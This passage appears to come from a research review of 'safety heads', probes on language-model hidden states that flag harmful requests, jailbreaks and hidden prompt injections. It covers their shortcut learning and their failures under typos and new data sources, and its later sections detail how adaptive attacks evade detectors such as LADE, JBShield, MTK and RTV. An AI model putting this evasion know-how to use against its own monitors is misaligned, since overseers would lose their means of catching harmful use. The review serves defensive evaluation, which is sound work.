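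An exit at layer 15 may not keep the model's refusals, even if the relevant weights lie below it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Among the blocks it tested, layers 8 to 11 had the strongest effect on refusal. But later layers still have to turn that early processing into words of refusal, and a Balcony exit skips most of them. The exit's added layer would have to learn this step from its training text.

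Safety training can work at several depths. Azizi and colleagues trained Huginn-0125, another looped model, to refuse harmful requests at randomly chosen depths. It then helped with at most 4.0% of harmful requests at every setting from 1 to 32 loops, compared with up to 19.4% after standard safety training. Accuracy at full depth did not fall.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Balcony results. If the Balcony models were base models, they would have refused few requests even at full depth, so stopping early would mainly have reduced their ability to answer.

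### Earlier claims about text and image classifiers

The idea that early exits make a model more robust is older than chat models. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020; not the Zhou and colleagues who trained classifiers on Llama 2) studied models that sort text into categories. They put a classifier after each layer and stopped the model once the prediction had stayed the same for a set number of layers in a row, called the patience.

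With a patience of two, a model whose first four layers predicted "negative", "positive", "positive" and "positive" would stop at layer 4. In their main tests, a patience of six made a 12-layer model 1.57 times as fast on average and slightly more accurate. They argued that later layers sometimes overturn a correct early prediction, and that an attacker would have to fool several classifiers at once.

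Early exit raised accuracy under a word-replacement attack from 5.5% to 19.3% on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and from 7.3% to 18.1% on Yelp reviews. Even with early exit, the model got more than 80% of the attacked inputs wrong.

However, *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the same kind of attack reduced the patience method's accuracy from 79–93% to 5–37% across seven tasks. It also showed that altered text could keep a model from exiting early, which cancelled much of the time saved. Training on altered examples didn't solve the problem, because the models either nearly stopped using their early exits or lost a lot of accuracy.

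The closest parallel to reading several inner layers comes from research on image classifiers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained linear probes on a classifier's layers, then altered images so that the last layer misclassified them. Probes on most earlier layers still gave the correct label. For example, when the full model labelled a picture of a dog as a car, the middle-layer probes still classified it as a dog.

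They therefore combined the predictions of several layers. In a simple average, one badly fooled layer could outweigh the others, so they adjusted the scores to a common scale and then used the third-highest score for each category. For example, if five layers gave a category adjusted scores of 0, −8, −9, −9 and −10, the combined score would be −9, despite the first layer's much higher score. The classifier also received each image at several resolutions with random noise.

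The best version correctly classified about 72% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. On CIFAR-10, combining the multi-resolution model's layers raised its score from 41% to 53%, and combining separately trained models produced the rest of the gain.

Stronger attacks removed most of this robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a publicly available version and reduced its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures correct for a bug in the first version of their test, which had allowed larger changes to the images than the rules permitted.

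Zhang and colleagues found that successful alterations existed, but the noise and the rule for combining layers had made them hard for a standard search to find. The same could be true of Llama 3's shallow exits, where the search for attack strings also made slow progress.

### What follows for safety heads that refuse

The Balcony result is weak evidence about whether a safety head would catch an attack. An exit writes the answer itself, so its low ability can limit how harmful that answer is. A safety head only scores the request, so if it misses an attack, the full model answers with all its abilities.

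Llama 2's weak result isn't evidence against safety heads either, because Najmuldeen and Mousavi measured what each exit wrote and did not check whether the hidden states of the attacked prompts still showed signs of harm. A string that makes a shallow exit comply could leave those signs in place, as a forced opening to the reply did in Kwon's experiment.

The looped models are better evidence for safety heads, because harm was still easy to detect at depths where the models had stopped refusing, but that finding covers only plain requests. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested attacks on images, and the middle layers withstood those aimed at the last layer. But attacking a layer's probe directly reduced that probe's accuracy to zero.

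A model with adjustable depth may need a safety head more than an ordinary model, since its own refusals can weaken when it runs fewer layers. The head can't be deeper than the shallowest exit, or some requests won't reach it. In a Balcony model, one head at layer 12 could serve all the exits, because the layers below them are frozen and give the same hidden states for a prompt whichever exit produces the answer. In a model that skips layers, the hidden states depend on which layers run, so developers would have to test a head on the different paths a prompt can take.

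## Do safety heads detect harm or familiar wording?

Most safety heads detect a mixture of harm and familiar wording, and the usual test can't separate the two. A head that makes almost no mistakes on prompts from its training sources may miss most harmful requests from a new source, or flag harmless requests worded like harmful ones. How much accuracy drops on new sources depends heavily on the training data, and several changes to that data and to how the head reads a prompt make the drop smaller.

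New phrasing, typing mistakes, an unfamiliar task or a long prompt can cause these failures even when nobody is targeting the head. Google's probes for Gemini, for example, performed poorly on prompts much longer than those in their training data.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers often pool prompts from several collections, train a head on a random 80% and test it on the other 20%. Prompts from every collection then appear in both parts, so a quirk that distinguishes one collection's prompts in training also distinguishes them in the test.

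Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a difference in punctuation between two widely used collections. Every harmful request from AdvBench ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the harmless instructions from Alpaca. A classifier that looked only for a final full stop would therefore flag all of these harmful requests and only 0.1% of the harmless instructions.

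| Test | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless Alpaca prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of AdvBench and Alpaca | 100% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench as a new harmful source | 0% | 0.1% |

On the random split this classifier looks almost perfect. It catches nothing from HarmBench, where no request ended that way. (Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before training any probes.)

Testing on a held-out source avoids this. The researcher trains on every collection except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection, so a cue that works only within one collection stops helping.

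Real shortcuts can work as well as the full stop. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only word frequencies reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied AI agents that read emails, files and web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts gave an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test, so their scores were weak evidence that they detected the hidden instructions.

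### How far performance falls on new sources

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections totalling about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, attempts to extract a password and ordinary messages. Fomin trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the user's message and compared the two ways of testing.

| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, held-out source |
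|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages hide large differences between sources. On Llama, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench requests when AdvBench was the missing source, but only 43% of HarmBench requests when HarmBench was. The probe caught 99% of one collection of hidden instructions on Llama, but none of the same collection on the smaller Qwen model.

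Some of this drop comes from an unfamiliar task rather than unfamiliar wording, because leaving out the password collection removes almost every training example of that kind of attack. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had evidently helped the head to recognise examples from the other.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the Wang and colleagues who surveyed jailbreak defences) found a much steeper fall. For each of seven models, they trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token. Each classifier learned from harmless examples in Alpaca and harmful ones in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on a random split was at least 98.8% for all seven models. The table shows the share of harmful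 requests that the same classifiers caught in two new collections.

| Model | HarmBench, after BeaverTailsEval | AdvBench, after BeaverTailsEval | HarmBench, after ForbiddenQuestions | AdvBench, after ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 34.2% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 41.7% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
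| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5% | 12.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5% | 43.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0% | 36.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Random guessing would have caught about half of the harmful requests. The heads also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of harmless prompts from Dolly, another new collection. Using a larger model or reading a different layer did not reliably help. On Llama 3.1 8B, heads trained with BeaverTailsEval caught 23% of AdvBench requests from the first layer, 32% from the middle and 42% from the last.

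The choice of sources probably explains part of the collapse. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly instructions. A head could do well in training by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, but it would then let most of AdvBench and HarmBench through.

Other heads have transferred well. Llorente-Saguer trained heads on 12 small models using only 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. The average AUC was 0.96 for separating HarmBench from Alpaca, and 0.98 for separating HarmBench from the alarming but harmless questions in XSTest. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes these results look better than Wang and colleagues' accuracies. Across all the test sources, the heads averaged an AUC of 0.98 but caught 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

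The threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. Doda's heads, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, caught more than 99% of plain AdvBench requests and at least 96% of HarmBench requests, although neither collection was in their training data. Wang and colleagues' figures therefore show how badly a head can fail after training on one narrow source, but are a poor estimate of how a typical head will perform.

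Even with these losses, a head can be more useful than a guard model on some kinds of input. At a threshold of 0.9, Fomin's Llama probe wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts from held-out sources, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%. The probe caught 60% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard caught 29%. However, it caught only 65% of plainly harmful requests, compared with Llama Guard's 97%.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

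To find out what their heads had learned, Wang and colleagues first tried a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, which counts how often single words and two- or three-word sequences occur in harmful and harmless prompts. On random splits it was 84% to 100% accurate, with most results above 95%. A classifier could therefore do well on these splits without understanding harm, though a probe could still have used more than the words.

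Wang and colleagues then tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A head that detected harm should not have flagged these prompts, but across three models and four collections of harmful prompts, the heads flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten versions.

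GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, changing their sentence patterns but not their meaning. The table gives accuracy for heads trained with Alpaca. The correct answer is "harmful" in the first column of results and "harmless" in the other two.

| Model | Source | Original | Harm removed, form kept | Harm removed, form changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
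| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads relied on instruction patterns, meaning the typical form and phrasing of harmful requests. The replacement kept the full stop, which could explain some of the AdvBench result, but the HarmBench figures were similar without that cue.

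The experiment has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals, and one of the examples changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A language model may well read that as a misspelling of the harmful phrase. They also did not reword the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the heads had classified those as harmless too, the recovery in the last column would only show that the heads treat GPT-4o's phrasing as harmless.

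The heads' other cue was trigger words. On the harmless half of XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, the heads flagged 40% to 80% of prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that similarly act as keyword extractors and flag discussions of game strategy. Its alternative training method makes the probe use evidence from a wider stretch of text, which corrected some of these errors.

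Some heads depend less on particular words. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms lowered AUC by only 0.7 percentage points, although just 820 of 4,000 prompts had a suitable rewrite. In most of its comparisons, probes on hidden states also beat a word-based classifier by at least 10 points. Heads can therefore learn more than vocabulary, though what they learn may not be purely harm.

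Information about harm is difficult to separate from information about a prompt's source. Fomin trained a classifier on the same hidden states to name the collection that a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 sources in the main test were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source often revealed whether a prompt was harmful. But removing the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered accuracy on held-out sources by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference, so some of the information about source was evidently also information about harm. Seven standard remedies, including removing these directions and several ways of reweighting the training data, changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

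### Typing mistakes

A misspelt word changes the hidden state sharply where it occurs. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that the hidden states of the original and misspelt word differed by an average angle of 43 to 56 degrees across three models. Within about ten tokens, the effect shrank to less than 15% of its original size.

A typo near the end of a prompt is a problem for any head that reads only the last token. In one example, misspelling "France" as "Crance" in a question about the country's capital moved the final hidden state by 44 degrees, although the model still answered "Paris". By comparison, two unrelated prompts differed by 35 degrees on average.

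David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 public collections, using Llama 3.1 8B. They then made small changes near the end of the test prompts, such as a wrong letter, a misplaced capital or a missing full stop, altering 3.3 characters per prompt on average. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a researcher who reported AUC alone would have missed most of the drop in detection.

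A larger classifier at the same token did no better, but reading more tokens improved detection a great deal. The table shows the change in detection at a 1% false positive rate, in percentage points. The last column covers a stress test with a typo in every second word.

| What the head reads | Changes near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
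| All tokens, equal weight | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging across tokens dilutes errors in a few words, but not errors in half of them. Heads that learn how much each token should count can give damaged ones less weight.

Developers who want to keep a last-token head have two other options. The first is to add typos to the training data, which brought detection on the altered prompts back up to 93.8%. The second, which worked better, is to add about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message, read the hidden state at the end of that text, and discard the text before the model replies. The effect of the typos had mostly faded by the end of the added text. With a probe trained at that position, detection was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on altered ones.

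New sources lowered detection far more than typos did. On seven held-out sources that contained both harmful and harmless prompts, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, even without typos. Adding the neutral text raised this to 47.2% but did not make the probe more resistant to typos on these sources. Typos lowered detection by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 points without it.

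### Requests inside longer prompts

The last token can also be a poor place to detect a request inside a long jailbreak template, and Doda's heads missed many such requests. Lowering the threshold would not have been a good fix, because the heads already flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless XSTest questions.

The heads seem to have learned a contrast that the templates disrupt. Each head first reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers, so it ignores changes in most directions. Doda calculated that the directions the head could read accounted for 2% to 4% of the squared length of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. For plain harmful requests, the share was 9% to 13%. Even so, letting the head read more directions did not reliably help.

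Doda's repair was the statistical model of the whole prompt. It compresses the hidden state at each token to 64 numbers and compares the resulting sequence, z, with the sequences typical of harmful and harmless prompts:

score = (1/T) × [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless)]

Dividing by T, the number of tokens, keeps long prompts from getting high scores just for being long. If a ten-token prompt has a log probability of −480 under the harmful model and −500 under the harmless one, its score is 2, so the harmful model fits it better. Doda set the threshold using only plain prompts. The method caught 97% to 98% of all the jailbreaks, with fewer false alarms on XSTest than the last-token heads.

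In the same study, Doda tried taking the highest score from any token, but this failed because it flagged every XSTest question. David and colleagues' version worked better, probably because they trained it to combine scores across the prompt, whereas Doda applied a head trained only on the last token to every position. However, David and colleagues did not test their version on XSTest.

Doda did not compare jailbreaks with harmless prompts of the same length, so some of the improvement could come from recognising long templates. Dividing by T doesn't rule this out, since long prompts may also differ in style. In one test in *Latent Safety Probes*, length alone outperformed the measure under study on Llama, with an AUC of 0.995 compared with 0.728.

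### Matching the training examples

More varied harmful examples can help, as the AdvBench and HarmBench results suggest, but they can also make a head flag too much, as Kwon found after adding a second harmful source. The head also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

Kale and Vishwanath built such examples for their agents. For each attack, they added a "clean twin", the same point in the same task without the hidden instruction, and a "look-alike" that kept the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The table shows the share of these harmless cases that the heads flagged on new tasks in familiar applications, as a median across six models.

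| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

The classifier stayed the same, and each addition mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. Adding twins stopped the head from relying on position in the conversation, and adding look-alikes stopped it from relying on formatting.

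The improvement carried over only partly to applications absent from training. On these applications, the final version, which also trained on attacks without special formatting, still flagged few twins and look-alikes. But at the default threshold it caught only 58% of unformatted attacks, while the standard probe caught 95%. The standard probe's detection rate was high partly because it flagged almost anything that looked like an instruction.

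*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar limit in detectors that read text rather than hidden states. Training on harmless prompts that resembled attacks did not transfer to similar harmless prompts from outside sources, with either 100 or 419 added examples. Matched examples need to cover the sources of the prompts a head will process in use.

### Asking the model before reading its state

Wang and colleagues' models could recognise harmful prompts that the heads missed. When asked to classify each prompt, three of the models were right on at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests and 99.8% of harmless instructions. A head might therefore do better if the model had already started to assess whether the prompt was harmful.

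Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, proposed prompted probing, which gives the model a description of the monitoring task and then applies a probe to the resulting hidden states. They found that it needed less training data and generalised well.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the instruction mattered. They used the same temporary addition as in the typo study but varied its content. In one version, they asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. In another, they asked it to choose between "A" and "B" without defining either. In others, they gave it an unrelated fact or told it to read carefully. They trained last-token probes and tested them on nine held-out sources of harmful prompts. The table gives averages across those sources.

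| Model | Measure | No addition | Choose A or B | Choose malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUC | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Caught at 1% false positives | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | AUC | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Caught at 1% false positives | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | AUC | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Caught at 1% false positives | 30% | 34% | 35% |

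Asking for a classification improved AUC even when the labels were meaningless. On Llama, the unrelated fact and the instruction to read carefully made almost no difference on average. Naming the real categories mattered more at the strict threshold, where meaningless labels reduced detection on Llama.

The benefit was greatest where the original head was weak. On Llama, the AUC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91, while the AUC for AdvBench was already 0.98 and had little room to rise. Heads that read many tokens also benefited in most cases, though the best wording varied between designs.

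The addition can also make a head worse. On Qwen, asking for "malicious" or "benign" reduced detection of password-extraction attempts from 15% to 0.5% at the strict threshold. Even with that wording, the heads missed about half of the harmful prompts from new sources on Llama, and more on the other two models.

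## Do safety heads hold when the attacker targets them?

Most safety heads fail when an attacker knows how they work and can see their weights. In one comparison, attacks aimed at four detectors that read a model's internals cut detection to between 0% and 28%. A few designs that read several layers did better, but mainly in their developers' own tests, which have weaknesses. Researchers know much less about attackers who see only refusals, as users of commercial chatbots usually do.

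### Why fixed attacks don't settle the matter

Developers usually test a safety head on attacks that existed before it did. Those attacks were optimised only to make the model answer, so a high detection rate may just mean that nobody has tried to fool the head. There is a precedent in image classification, where Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors of altered images in 2017 with attacks designed for those detectors.

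Safety heads can do far worse against adaptive attacks than against plain harmful prompts. The mid-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked most plain harmful prompts but none of the adaptive attacks, which had moved the scores of harmful prompts into the range the probe gave to harmless ones. The attacks had changed the signal the probe relied on, so the model wasn't ignoring an intact warning.

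*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with the help of probes to give fewer harmful answers. The models resisted two existing attacks, but the paper warns that such attacks "cannot establish model security" because they don't target the probes.

### What the attacker can see

A result against a targeted attack depends on how much the attacker knows.

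| The attacker sees | Example | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Someone who hides instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read | Prompts prepared elsewhere, with no word on whether they worked |
| Refusals only | A user of a commercial chatbot | Trying variations and keeping those that get an answer |
| Scores | A customer of a service that returns a harm score | Learning whether a change helped, even when the system still refuses |
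| Weights | Anyone, if the developer publishes both the model and the head | Calculating which changes would help, with unlimited private attempts |

Khatri and colleagues assume an outside attacker who can't see the model's weights, training data or internals. Most adaptive tests assume a worst case, in which the attacker has the weights of both the model and the head. A head that withstands these tests should also withstand weaker attackers, but one that fails them might still stop a chatbot user, who can't calculate which changes to try. Anthropic's human red-teaming of Claude is closer to that user's situation.

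Attackers don't always need the weights, though. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), Blandfort and Graham found weaknesses in a probe without access to its internals.

### Meeting two conditions at once

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the head and still draws a useful harmful answer from the model. The attacker can work on these two aims more or less independently when the guard is a separate model, since one network classifies the prompt and another answers it. A safety head takes its input from the same computation that produces the answer. If the model has to represent a harmful task to carry it out, a prompt that prevents the head from detecting the task may also prevent the model from representing it. The answer might then be vague, wrong or about something else.

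That argument assumes the head reads the information that the model needs for its answer. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B responds to movement in only one direction, w, out of 4,096. A hidden state can move in all the others without changing the score at all. The shortest distance to the probe's boundary is

distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

In the earlier three-number probe example, the first prompt had a total of 1.5. The length of w is about 1.10, so a shift of about 1.36 in the right direction would bring the prompt to the boundary, where its score is 0.5. After that shift, the model might still have all the information it needs to answer.

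*Latent Safety Probes* reports that small changes made directly to the hidden states of ten chat models reduced the probes' AUC to between 0.000 and 0.002. An AUC of 0 means that the probe ranks every harmful prompt below every harmless one, so the changes reversed the scores without erasing the information. This attacker was stronger than any in the table, because someone who can only write prompts can't set hidden states directly. The experiment left the models' replies unchanged and did not test whether text could produce the same changes.

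A single change to the text might also achieve both aims. Safety heads often read early or middle layers, where *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found that jailbreaks shift hidden states most strongly. Chua and colleagues' earlier finding also suggests this is possible, since disguising a request as computer code weakened both the harm and refusal signals, although nobody had aimed that attack at a head.

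### A comparison with guard models

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared LADE, a detector that shares the model's computation, with four guard models that don't. LADE reads the next-token distribution at the start of the reply, so it isn't an inner-layer head. It uses the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests. If their probabilities for a new request are close enough to those for stored harmful requests, LADE blocks it.

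The attacks on each detector used 50 harmful prompts, full knowledge of how the detector worked, and the same search budget. The model under attack was Llama 3 8B.

| Detector | Detection, ordinary attack | Detection, attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

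LADE still caught 24 of the 50 prompts, while WildGuard caught 11. Across four models, LADE's average under attack was 42%. Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's performance to two conditions an attacker has to meet together, changing the model's next-word distribution and still getting a harmful answer from the same model.

The numbers support that explanation only weakly. They measure how many prompts each detector flagged, but not how many of the unflagged prompts drew a harmful answer. The two aims also may not conflict in LADE's case, because an attack usually tries to make the model open with an agreeable phrase, and harmless requests tend to get agreeable openings too.

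### Informed attacks on inner-layer detectors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of detectors that read a model's internals in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who retested the image classifier.) They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then attacked it with full access to the weights of both the detector and the model.

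| Detector | What it reads | Llama 2: harmful answers | Llama 2: detection | Vicuna: harmful answers | Vicuna: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Refusal signal in selected layers | 81% | 4% | 90% | 0% |
| SaP | One inner layer | 62% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Hidden State Filter | Last layer | 67% | 28% | 90% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 57% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| MTK | All layers | 72% | 76% | 88% | 85% |

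The "harmful answers" columns show how often the attack would have worked if nothing had blocked it. Gradients measure how small changes to the model's weights would affect its reply.

The two conditions offered little protection with the first four detectors. SaP detected none of the attacks on Vicuna, and 92% of them produced a harmful answer. The Hidden State Filter had done well against existing attacks in its developers' tests, but it also detected none of the attacks on Vicuna once they were adapted to it.

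MTK, the team's own design, stores 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If 20 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one and the next ten are harmless, the average is 25.5. A 32-layer model gives 32 averages, and MTK flags a prompt if their sequence is unusual for a harmless prompt. Jailbreaks tended to move between harmful and harmless neighbours from layer to layer.

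To measure how often an attack both evades detection and works, Zhang and colleagues multiply two averages:

evasion success = harmful answers × (1 − detection)

For MTK on Llama 2, this is 0.72 × 0.24, or about 17%. Multiplying is correct only if the two outcomes are independent, and the argument for safety heads is that they aren't. With the same averages, the true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if no prompt that evaded MTK got a harmful answer, to 24%, if all of them did.

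Their other results are better evidence of a conflict between evading MTK and getting harmful answers. They tried three versions of the attack on Llama 2, varying how much weight each gave to evasion. In the first version, MTK's detection rate fell from 80% at the lowest weight to 29% at the highest, but the rate of harmful answers also fell, from 62% to 21%. In the second, harmful answers almost disappeared once evasion had more than a small weight. The third kept the rate of harmful answers above 50% at every weight, but MTK's detection rate never fell below 71%.

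However, ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't directly calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect MTK's score, and the team had to use approximations. MTK may therefore have the same weakness as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's image classifier, which looked robust until other researchers used a better search.

### JBShield and its replacement

How well another detector held up depended heavily on who designed the attack. *JBShield* (2025) describes a system that looks for two signals in the hidden states, one for harmful content and one typical of jailbreaks. The system reads each signal from a single layer and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds.

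Its developers tested it against three attacks adapted to it, with 50 prompts per attack on each of five models. None succeeded on Llama 3 8B, and the highest rate on any model was 18%. (The paper's text gives an average of 0.4% for one of the attacks, but its own figures for the five models average 3.6%.)

Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger attack in *Revisiting JBShield*. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% in the best one. These rates exclude requests for which the search found no candidate prompt. In the best setting, the attack succeeded on about 47 of all 100 requests. The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold every time, but the harmful-content signal almost never did, and JBShield needed both to detect an attack.

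JBShield can also adjust the model's hidden states instead of refusing. With this adjustment, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called RTV. It measures how closely the hidden states match the model's refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the prompt's last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers. RTV calculates their Mahalanobis distance from a group of ordinary harmless prompts and a group of plainly harmful ones, and takes the smaller of the two:

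score = min(d_harmless, d_harmful)

A high score means the prompt resembles neither group. A prompt at distances of 7 and 9 scores 7, while one at distances of 9 and 2 scores only 2, even though it looks harmful. RTV therefore lets plainly harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. An attack aimed at RTV succeeded on only 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many search steps. Derya and Sunar argue that the attacker's two goals conflict, because getting an answer means weakening the refusal signal, while passing for a harmless prompt requires a particular pattern of that signal across three layers.

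Part of the formula printed for this attack rewards prompts for moving away from the harmless group, but evading RTV requires moving towards it. If the experiment used the formula as printed, that part worked against the attack. In a trial, the attack did best when that part had the least weight, which is consistent with the experiment having used the formula as printed.

RTV also missed many jailbreaks that were not designed to evade it. It failed to flag 42% of prompts from an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and 28% from another attack that produces fluent text. The 7% figure is therefore not an upper limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

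Sentinel's results are similarly mixed. Liu and colleagues say that its accuracy stays above 94% even when attackers know its weights, but this is hard to reconcile with their separate test, in which adaptive attacks evaded it more than half the time in some cases. The full version was harder to evade than the single-layer one, but reading more activations doesn't by itself prevent evasion. In *Obfuscated Activations* (2024), Bailey and colleagues got past detectors that apply Mahalanobis distance to whole hidden states.

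### Training on attacks that worked

An obvious remedy is to add the prompts that fooled a head to its training data. Lee and colleagues tried something similar by giving LADE a second set of stored examples, taken from jailbreaks that had evaded it. LADE then detected 93.5% of new jailbreaks of the same kind, up from 42%, but it also flagged 5.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

A new attack on the improved version of LADE cut its detection rate from 96% to 48%. The original LADE detected 24% under attack, so the extra examples doubled detection, but about half of the prompts still got through. LADE only had to store the new examples, so this doesn't show what retraining an inner-layer head would achieve.

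More examples of ordinary jailbreaks may not help much. Derya and Sunar refitted JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt and repeated their attack each time. The attack succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time, and the defence did not steadily improve as the number of examples grew.

### Combining safeguards that fail differently

Like the layers of a safety head, two safeguards are more useful together if they miss different prompts. Suppose they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

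p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each misses 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, 4% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* examines seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, including two probes, a guard model and a filter for improbable text. The researchers attacked each one separately and compared which harmful requests got through. Any two safeguards look alike because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so they also ran the same attack twice with no safeguard as a baseline. Those two runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more alike than the two runs, or different enough to show that the two safeguards protected independently.

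Most of the safeguards made little difference. Without any of them, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model reduced this to 3%, but neither probe made a clear difference. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Calculations based on testing each safeguard separately underestimated how often attacks got past the whole set.

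This is consistent with Sentinel's gain from reading several layers, because Sentinel chose its layers for their different weaknesses, while the safeguards in this set merely worked in different ways.

### Hiding or changing the head

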